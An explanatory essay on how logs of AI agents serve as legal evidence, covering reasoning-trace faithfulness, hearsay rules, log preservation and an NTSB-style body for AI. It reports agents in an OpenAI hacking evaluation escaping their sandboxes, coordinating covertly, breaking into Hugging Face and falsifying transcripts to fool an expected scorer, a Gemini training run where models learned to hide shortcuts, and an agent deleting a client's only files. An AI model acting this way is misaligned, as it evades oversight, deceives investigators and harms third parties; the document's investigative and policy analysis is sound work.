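German courts rely less on what each side can afford. In a criminal case the judges must investigate the facts themselves, and they normally choose the expert and decide what to ask. In the parked-truck case, a manufacturer that hired an expert might ask only whether the log recorded an override, but a court could also ask how often the detector mistakes a startled movement for a deliberate one. The judges must explain in writing why they accepted the expert's answer, whereas the jurors in the Micah Lee case gave no reasons. Gless and colleagues conclude that borrowing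 parts of this approach would improve American evidence law.

Critics of court-appointed experts worry that judges will defer to one person who may be wrong, or who may have worked for the car industry. German defendants can question the expert and ask for another, but the court can refuse if it thinks the first has settled the matter. The state pays for the expert at first, although a convicted defendant usually has to repay it. US federal judges can also appoint experts under Rule 706, but rarely do.

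A neutral expert still needs a way to decode the manufacturer's log format. A German criminal court can order a company to hand over data, but it may need help from US authorities to enforce the order if the server and the engineers are in California.

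## What the logs of AI agents show and how far to trust them

A driver's lawyer needs an expert to find out what "mode 3" means in a car's log. The logs of an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on computers using software tools) are easier to read because much of their content is in plain English. They may even include a stated reason for an action, but the model wrote it, and it may not be the real reason.

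Suppose an architecture firm runs an agent on an office computer. An employee tells it to tidy up a project folder, and it deletes the only copy of a client's drawings. The client sues the firm. The agent's record contains the line "I will delete the file to save space" just before the deletion.

### What an agent leaves behind

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the records of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send emails, control a browser and run commands on its user's computer. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks, and compared copies of the disk to see which files each task had changed. The richest record was the session transcript, which holds the user's messages and the model's replies, tool calls and reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action).

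The architecture firm's records might look like this:

| Layer | Example | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and inputs | "Tidy up the project folder", plus any files or web pages the agent read | People and other software |
| Reasoning trace | "I will delete the file to save space" | The model, though its provider may have summarised it |
| Tool call | A command to delete the drawings | The model |
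| Tool result | Exit code 0, meaning the command succeeded | The software that ran the command |
| Model output | "I've tidied the folder" | The model |
| Records of the machine acted upon | A file system entry for the deletion at 14:02:11 | The operating system |
| Version and settings | The model's name, its permissions and the tools it could use | The agent's software, from settings people chose |

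An expert can treat the exit code and the file system entry as recorded measurements, like a wheel speed, because other software produced them. The model wrote the reasoning trace and the reply to the employee, and either could be wrong. For example, a model can report that it has tidied a folder when the command failed. The model also wrote the tool call, but that is more reliable because its text is the actual command.

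Engineers program a car to record "driver override" under set conditions, such as a certain steering force, so an expert can find out exactly what triggers the entry. An AI agent's reasoning trace also gives reasons, such as "to save space", but no such rule determines when the model writes them.

OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it in the result, so an examiner can match each call to its result. It also keeps a runtime log, separate from the transcript, of when each tool started and finished. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, usually when it starts up. An employee who restarts the agent two days after an incident could therefore delete the log needed for this comparison, much as reconnecting a wrecked car's battery can overwrite the car's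 log.

The transcript could mislead a lawyer about what people said and knew. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's transcript attributes the instructions to the "user", although no person wrote them. With some models, OpenClaw also hides the reasoning and tool details from the human user, so the line about saving space doesn't show that the employee knew what the agent was about to do.

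Some important material may be missing from the logs. OpenClaw assembles the model's input from the conversation, memory files and standing instructions, but doesn't save all of it. Gruber and Hilgert also found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of the reasoning, plus an encrypted version that an examiner can't read. The line about saving space might therefore come from a summary rather than the model's original text.

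Other systems may leave less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert discuss an earlier examination of Microsoft's AutoGen that recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of tool use, partly because the examiners had not looked for them. *FALC* (2026), a proposed model for AI forensics, also lists caches and operating-system traces, which could help if the transcript is missing.

### Records the agent did not write

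A record is stronger evidence if the agent could not write or change it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent, a server that grants permissions, and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep records.

For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash. For another, the agent's log shows that the user confirmed the email in a chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the second email alone contradicts the firm's claim. An auditor who had only the agent's log might have accepted the chat confirmation as approval.

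A log with matching hashes may still be incomplete because, as Zhao points out, nothing in it can reveal an action the agent never logged. An examiner can look for missing actions only by comparing the log with an outside record, such as a backup server's nightly list of the files in the project folder.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and distinguishes logging built into an agent's software from logging at its boundaries, such as at a gateway that its requests must pass through. Built-in logging can capture plans and reasoning. Boundary logging usually captures less but doesn't depend on the agent's own software, so a court would ideally have both.

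### How they compare with a vehicle's log

| | Event data recorder (EDR) | Driving-system log | AI agent's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A sharp change in speed, or an airbag | Often a warning, a change of control or a crash | Each step of a task, if logging is on |
| How much it covers | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 in newer cars | Varies by manufacturer | Potentially the whole task |
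| Standard format | Yes, under Part 563 | Not in the United States | No single required format |
| Independence from the system | Partial, because it may share sensors with the driving software | Low, because the driving software usually writes it | Low for the transcript, higher for outside servers |
| Can anyone replay the event? | No, but an expert can reconstruct the car's movement | Sometimes, with the saved sensor data and the same software | They can repeat the task, but the agent may act differently |

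An agent's records can cover far more of an event than a car's, but the law may not require anyone to keep them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. According to ComplexDiscovery, a July 2026 regulation postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An assistant that tidies folders would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties would probably not apply to it.

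*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the logging provisions do not specify fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation to other agents. It also warns that keeping logs for six months may not be enough if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually and nobody notices until later.

The model's provider may also have a copy, but often only briefly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. The client's lawyer should therefore send a preservation letter to the provider as well as to the architecture firm.

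Courts can order an AI provider to keep and hand over its logs. *New York Times v. Microsoft* is a copyright case about the training and output of OpenAI's models. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's output logs from the time of the complaint had not survived, and that the court issued a preservation order in May 2025. In December, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs.

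### Why a rerun may turn out differently

An engineer can sometimes feed a car's saved sensor data through the same software version and get the same labels. With an agent, the same instruction may produce a different series of actions. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular chores. They identify three causes:

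- The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may pick a different tool or plan.
- Its input changes as the agent's memory and working files change.
- Websites and other outside services may respond differently.

Small differences add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 choices and has a 95 percent chance of repeating each one, it has about a 36 percent chance of repeating all 20.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system version, the random seed, and the temperature, which controls how much the model's word choices vary. These details make a rerun more informative, but they don't restore an old web page or a memory file that someone has since changed. The provider may also have withdrawn the model.

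If the agent doesn't delete the drawings in a single rerun, the original log could still be true. Many reruns are more useful. If the agent deletes the drawings in 30 of 100 reruns, the firm will struggle to argue that the deletion was a freak event, although the result won't show why it happened on the day in question.

### Whether the trace gives the real reason

Some of the most worrying recent evidence comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of earning a good score without properly doing the task. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

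The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) adds that shortcut-related words became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause, though this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model.

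The change makes a clean trace, one that mentions no shortcut, weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 500 of 1,000 tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. At the starting rate, it would fail to mention 56 of the 500 shortcuts, so about 10 percent of the 556 clean traces would come from tasks where it took one. At the final rate, it would fail to mention 182, and the share would rise to about 27 percent of 682 clean traces. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a trace that describes one remains useful evidence. A lawyer relying on a trace should ask the provider whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

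Models can omit important influences even without such a penalty. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review, reports that models trained to reason do better than others on such tests, but warns that a model can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

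Hint tests are deliberately awkward for the model because it might be expected to ignore the hint. An agent deleting files may have less reason to omit its motive, so the low figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary traces are wrong. It does show that a fluent trace can omit what changed the answer.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's stated decision from its stated reasons. Three models played poker in a simulator, and a program compared each model's stated decision with its move. The two differed in only 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

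When the program looked for the decision in ordinary text instead of a labelled line, the apparent disagreement for Haiku and Gemini rose to between 22 and 26 percent. The program often picked a move the model had mentioned but rejected. A lawyer who quotes one line from a long trace could make the same mistake, because "I will delete the file" might come just before "but archiving it would be safer".

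The models' decisions followed less consistently from their reasons. In a second test, Haiku had to write down its chance of winning, the cost of staying in, the rule it was following and its decision. In 218 of the 653 wrong decisions that the program could analyse, the inputs and rule were sound but the decision didn't follow from them. Nearly all of these decisions were too cautious. In one, Haiku should have raised under its own rule, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

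The study used poker, which is very different from office work, and models well behind the best now available. It also tested whether decisions followed logically from the stated reasons, not whether those reasons caused them. Still, it suggests that an agent's statement of what it will do ("I will delete the file") deserves more trust than its stated reason ("to save space").

Researchers can test whether a trace causes an action by changing the trace and seeing whether the action changes too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives the example of a driving model whose trace contains the plan "lane keeping". If someone changes the plan to "turn right" and the car would still go straight, the plan in the trace isn't controlling the car. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Deciding to delete a file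 takes little reasoning, so the trace may have had little influence on the decision.

An investigator can use a reasoning trace as a lead even when it would be weak proof in court. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching cheating than looking only at its actions and outputs.

### One line in court

Suppose the client offers a line from the agent's reasoning, "I will delete the file to save space", as evidence against the architecture firm. The general rules of evidence are fairly settled, but applying them to an agent's reasoning mostly requires analogy.

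The client must first show that the line is genuine under Rule 901(a). A forensic copy of the transcript, a matching tool call and a file system entry from the same second should easily be enough to show that it came from this agent's session. She should be careful about calling the line "the model's reasoning", because she would then have to address the possibility that it is only a provider's summary. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) argues that an investigator who offers generated text as evidence should also be ready to explain how the model produced it, using the model's files and settings.

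The federal cases on machine output suggest that a line in an AI agent's reasoning trace isn't anyone's statement, since the hearsay rule defines a declarant as "the person who made the statement", as a Pace University law blog notes. But the leading cases concerned blood tests and a map marker, and a judge might hesitate to treat a sentence beginning with "I" the same way. It is reasonable to apply those cases to a reasoning trace, but doing so extends the law beyond what they decided.

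A trace can also include what a person said. If the line had been "The employee says the client has copies, so I will delete the file", the employee's claim about the copies would still be a human statement. A party offering that claim to prove that the client had copies would need a hearsay exception or exclusion.

If an employee had written "I will delete the file to save space", Rule 803(3) would probably allow it as evidence of the employee's plan and motive. That exception assumes that people usually know their own intentions. Research on reasoning traces gives good reason to doubt that assumption for a model, so a judge shouldn't automatically treat the trace as if an employee had written it.

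The client may prefer to argue that the line is the firm's own admission. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a plaintiff use an employee's words against the company. *Chapter V Hearsay* explains that the rule also covers statements by the company's agents and statements the company has adopted. The client needs this rule only if the judge treats the trace as a statement rather than machine output.

The word "agent" doesn't help her much. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law, which treats programs as tools of the people who use them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also warns that software doesn't become a legal agent by looking and acting like one. Neither paper settles how a court would read Rule 801(d)(2), but in light of both, the argument that an AI agent is the firm's "agent" or "employee" looks weak.

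The argument for adoption is stronger if someone at the firm endorsed the line. A manager who sent it to the client with the message "this is what happened" may have adopted it. Storing a transcript that nobody had read probably wouldn't count as adoption. An email that the agent sent to customers in the firm's name would be harder to decide, because the firm had authorised the agent to write on its behalf.

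A firm can be responsible for what its agent did even if the agent's trace doesn't count as the firm's admission. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The decision concerned liability rather than evidence, and it doesn't bind American courts.

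If the timestamps are reliable, the line is strong evidence that the agent's software recorded those words before the deletion, and good evidence that the deletion was not a random disk failure. It is much weaker evidence that the agent deleted the drawings because space was short. A standing instruction or hidden text in a file could have prompted the deletion, and the model could still have written a plausible reason.

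An expert could check the agent's stated reason against the other records. If the disk was 98 percent full and the agent had checked the free space a moment earlier, the reason becomes more believable. The expert could also run the task 100 times with a nearly full disk and 100 times with a nearly empty one. If the agent deleted the drawings 40 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, space probably mattered. If it deleted them 40 times and 38 times, space probably didn't matter, however often it came up in the traces.

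*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) proposes a stricter philosophical test for treating a model's report as evidence of its inner states. The report qualifies only if training didn't make that form of report the model's default, or if researchers identify the state independently and show that changing it changes the report. Courts don't require anything like this to find a log line genuine. But if the client uses an expert to present the line as a true explanation, Rule 702 requires a reliable basis for the expert's opinion. The stalled Rule 707 proposal could require something similar when there is no expert.

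The client may not need to prove why the agent deleted her drawings. If she argues that the firm was careless to let an agent delete the only copy without asking anyone, the permission settings, the tool call and the missing backup matter much more than the line about saving space.

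## Investigating an incident caused by AI agents

The architecture firm's client has to read only one agent's transcript to explain one deletion. In a larger incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a channel they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. As in many crash cases, the company under investigation held most of the records. But some of these agents had worked out how to falsify their transcripts, whereas crash investigators don't usually have to worry that a car falsified its own log.

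### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can hack into software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

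Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. From July 8, they used a shared internal service to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and they broke into parts of the site between July 11 and July 13.

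Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. The match is persuasive because the two companies had gathered their records separately, much as Volvo's modules and Uber's log recorded the Tempe crash separately.

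### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

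- OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and the effects of its training were out of scope.
- The researchers could describe the scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.
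- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later calculated that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search, and the researchers learned only then that agents had falsified some entries. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them, but even an honest selection can omit important evidence, which is why the NTSB asked Uber for a full playback as well as a summary.

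The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and closed even to its own staff. They could publish only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning and had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that, when drafting the report, they considered the risk that it would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

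OpenAI could have refused the researchers access, and can refuse next time, as a commenter pointed out on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The commenter went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since the researchers obtained more data by pressing for it and disclosed the limits on their work.

### How the researchers counted the agents

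The figure of about 1,200 agents is based mainly on a text search. OpenAI searched ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the message board's address. It found the address in 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in all.

To check for missing transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the source of each. The agents found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages, a likely source for six more, and no source for the last one. If the transcripts had covered only 95 percent of the messages, the chance of a result this good would have been less than 4 percent, so the researchers' estimate of "well over 95%" is reasonable. But because the researchers sampled messages rather than agents, the test could miss agents that wrote very little.

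The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or had clearly helped, for example by searching for exposed credentials. A stricter definition of joining the attack would give a lower number. The model can also make mistakes. When it searched for falsified entries, it missed some that the researchers had found another way.

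An expert could defend the first figure by showing the search and its results. The second figure is closer to a "pedestrian" label in a driving log because it comes from a classifier, and a judge applying Rule 702 should ask how often that classifier is wrong. Having people check a few hundred transcripts would give a useful estimate of the error rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, since agents running on it had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it often described events from the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious code change an innocent description. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out. People could not have read all the transcripts in six days, since they often ran to millions of words or word fragments.

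The evidence of motive is even weaker. An AI classifier tagged 97 of 100 attacking agents as seeking information about how the test was scored, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' work. The researchers did not check these tags in detail, and a reasoning trace may not show the real reason for an action.

### Records within the agents' reach

The agents' reasoning traces show that many expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents worked together on ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries like this. The ones researchers found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to spot.

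A tool call is normally better evidence than the model's explanation of it, but only if the agent can't tamper with the software that runs and records its commands. In this case, the reasoning traces were sometimes the better evidence because they contained the agents' plans to falsify entries. The agents apparently didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning.

Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The message board was less secure. By July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until July 20. An agent could have deleted or changed messages in between, and the researchers had no transcripts from July 19 to check. They thought tampering was unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and every earlier attempt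 the researchers saw had failed.

A hash computed on July 20 would prove only that nobody had changed the copy since then. A judge would probably still admit a message from the board as evidence, because the matching transcript would usually show an agent writing it. A message without a matching transcript would deserve much less weight.

Login records also would not show which agent had acted, because OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the shared service. The researchers had to match messages with transcripts instead. The agents had trouble identifying one another too, and on July 13 nineteen of them published keys so that others could check who had signed a message. They signed only a few hundred of the more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

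### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

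Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, so the gap alone doesn't prove deception. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

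The logs from before the attack may be the most important in this case. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the shared service as a message board, and the staff decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The staff took the service offline, saved its storage and blocked the known weaknesses, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. These events support California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI can answer that it fixed what it had found and that the agents then used a flaw nobody knew about.

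The METR and Redwood report won't help much with this question, because it leaves out OpenAI's safeguards and response. California will need the alerts, the staff's messages about them and the records of who decided to continue. It may already have some of these, since it subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. OpenAI's technical report should also be useful to the state, which can offer it as the company's own statement. The outside researchers' report is harder to use, because it would face hearsay objections if the researchers did not testify.

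The suit is only three weeks old, so any serious arguments about access to logs are probably still to come. One may concern legal privilege. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping its lawyers, which could allow it to withhold some of the experts' analysis. But giving the original logs to a lawyer would not by itself make them privileged.

The parties may also argue over access to the research model. California's experts might want to repeat the test to see how often agents break out, which they can't do without the model. A protective order could guard OpenAI's trade secrets, but a model that has already hacked another company is also dangerous to run. A supervised test on isolated computers might be a reasonable compromise.

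### The European inquiries

The European Commission is looking into this incident and another in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

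*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that the European Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act's rules on transparency and reducing risk.

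The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The people Stanciuc cites say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to defend when AI agents break into someone else's computers.

The investigators could read the transcripts because OpenAI had chosen to keep them. The Act's logging duties would not have helped much, because they have not taken effect yet and would probably not cover an unreleased research model anyway.

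### Preserving logs without exposing users

A court order to keep logs can protect evidence but also affect people outside the case. In the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, for example, a 2025 preservation order covered ChatGPT's output logs, which the newspaper needed to show what the system had produced. Those logs contained the conversations of users who were not parties to the lawsuit.

People tell a chatbot about illnesses, debts and problems at work. If they delete a conversation, they reasonably expect it to disappear, and an order that covers deleted conversations overrides their decision to delete it. Anonymising the logs removes the account details but may leave a name or address that someone typed.

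The conflict is smaller in the Hugging Face case because the transcripts came from tests. A judge could order OpenAI to keep everything from the evaluation without making it keep any ChatGPT user's conversations. The transcripts may still contain stolen passwords and private data, since the agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The court could order OpenAI to preserve the full record under seal and remove such material from the copies it gives the other side.

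An incident involving a public assistant would be harder to investigate, because nobody may know at first which users it affected. It would be sensible to keep a broad set of logs for a few weeks while investigators find the relevant sessions, then delete the rest. A judge can also order logs to be kept without ordering them to be disclosed.

### An NTSB for AI?

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep three kinds of information for investigators: activity logs, system documentation along with access to the system, and details of the agent's tools. By that standard, OpenAI provided most of the relevant activity logs and explained the shared service, but gave no access to the main model.

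METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log misbehaviour by their agents and open the worst cases to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. METR's own work at OpenAI covered only the first question.

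*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports does not reduce risk unless someone analyses the causes, and that this kind of analysis is still at an early stage for AI.

The LessWrong commenter wanted a neutral body with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and a law to force companies to accept it if they won't volunteer. The difference from what happened at OpenAI is considerable:

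| | An NTSB crash investigation | The METR and Redwood investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions |
| How investigators get records | They can demand them by subpoena | They asked OpenAI |
| Who controls confidential material | The NTSB can publish what it needs for a key finding, after giving notice | OpenAI could remove it |
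| What outsiders can check | A public docket of factual reports | The published report and 30 passages of original reasoning |
| How long it takes | Often more than a year | About six weeks from the end of the attack |

The voluntary approach has the advantage of speed. Other companies were running similar tests in August 2026 and needed to know about the risk before 2027. An agency could also inform companies quickly by publishing early factual reports, as the NTSB does.

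Government investigators already handle trade secrets and can read details without publishing them. Companies would still object that an agency might leak their research methods. OpenAI removed details about how it trained and ran its models for that reason, and competitors could probably learn something from them. A stronger objection is that few people can do this work, and most of them work for AI companies or depend on their cooperation. The NTSB handles this by borrowing engineers from the company under investigation and excluding them from the final analysis, which could work for AI too.

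An agency could not investigate every incident, given that one company has acknowledged more than 80. The law would need a threshold, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, which the Hugging Face attack would clearly meet. Voluntary investigations could continue for incidents below the threshold.

Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the agency's reports out of damages suits, as it does with the NTSB's. Repeating the Hugging Face analysis could cost a plaintiff hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it would be fairer to let plaintiffs use the agency's decoded data and factual findings, even if they couldn't use its opinion about the cause.

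### Which lessons carry over from cars

The federal standard for event data recorders is useful because it sets a fixed minimum record, so investigators know what a compliant recorder should contain. A rule for AI agents could require at least the time, command, result and model version of every action, though agents use such different tools that no list could cover everything they do.

OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of hours could reverse the order in which two agents acted and mislead investigators about which one started something. Time-stamping each action would be an easy way to avoid this.

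A car can save the last 20 seconds of data when the airbag fires, but nothing comparable happens when an agent starts to misbehave. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended, so a useful recorder for agents would have to run all the time and keep several weeks of data.

Storing the logs from tests like these would be affordable. If 30,000 agents each produced 20 megabytes of text, the total would be 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping every conversation of a billion users would be far more expensive and intrusive, so the duty to keep logs could be limited to agents that can run commands or reach other computers.

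An independent copy of the logs is even more useful for investigating agents than for investigating cars. A car's software doesn't normally try to break into the manufacturer's server, whereas these agents gained control of the system that held their messages. The copy has to be stored where the agents can't write to it, with separate login credentials. Records kept by the victim, Hugging Face, may not be completely safe either, because the agents also gained high-level access to parts of its systems.

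Companies may not want to send their models' raw reasoning to an outsider, but they could send hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Suppose OpenAI had hashed each hour's messages and immediately sent the hash to an outside organisation. If an agent had gone back on July 19 and altered a message from July 11, that hour's messages would no longer match their hash. The outside organisation would hold only the hashes, so there would be little risk to secrecy or privacy. The hashes could not be used to restore the original message or to detect an entry that an agent had falsified when first writing it.

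AI agents' logs can be hard for outsiders to decode, even though they are mostly in ordinary words. The messages on the board were full of invented names and abbreviations, and no engineer has a key to them as one would for a code like "mode 3". The researchers often needed the surrounding transcript to understand a message.

Outsiders also need an AI model to read this much text, and the developer may control that model too. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. The METR and Redwood researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a model version without the filters. Developers should be able to approve trusted investigators in advance, and an investigator should use models from more than one company,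 which would cost more but make a shared error or bias easier to notice.

An AI company has much the same duty to preserve evidence as a carmaker. By July 20, OpenAI knew that its agents had probably broken into another company, so it could reasonably expect a lawsuit. Preservation is harder, though, because the incident may still be going on. Police can leave a wrecked car without power for months, but a company has to shut down and rebuild compromised computers before the agents do more harm.

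OpenAI wiped and rebuilt compromised machines. This made sense for security but could have destroyed evidence on any machine it had not copied first. OpenAI says it preserved some of the agents' files before removing them. California's lawyers should ask for a list of the rebuilt machines that shows when each was copied and wiped. If a machine was too dangerous to leave running during copying, the company could disconnect it and keep the disk, as investigators disconnect a car's battery and keep its driving computer.
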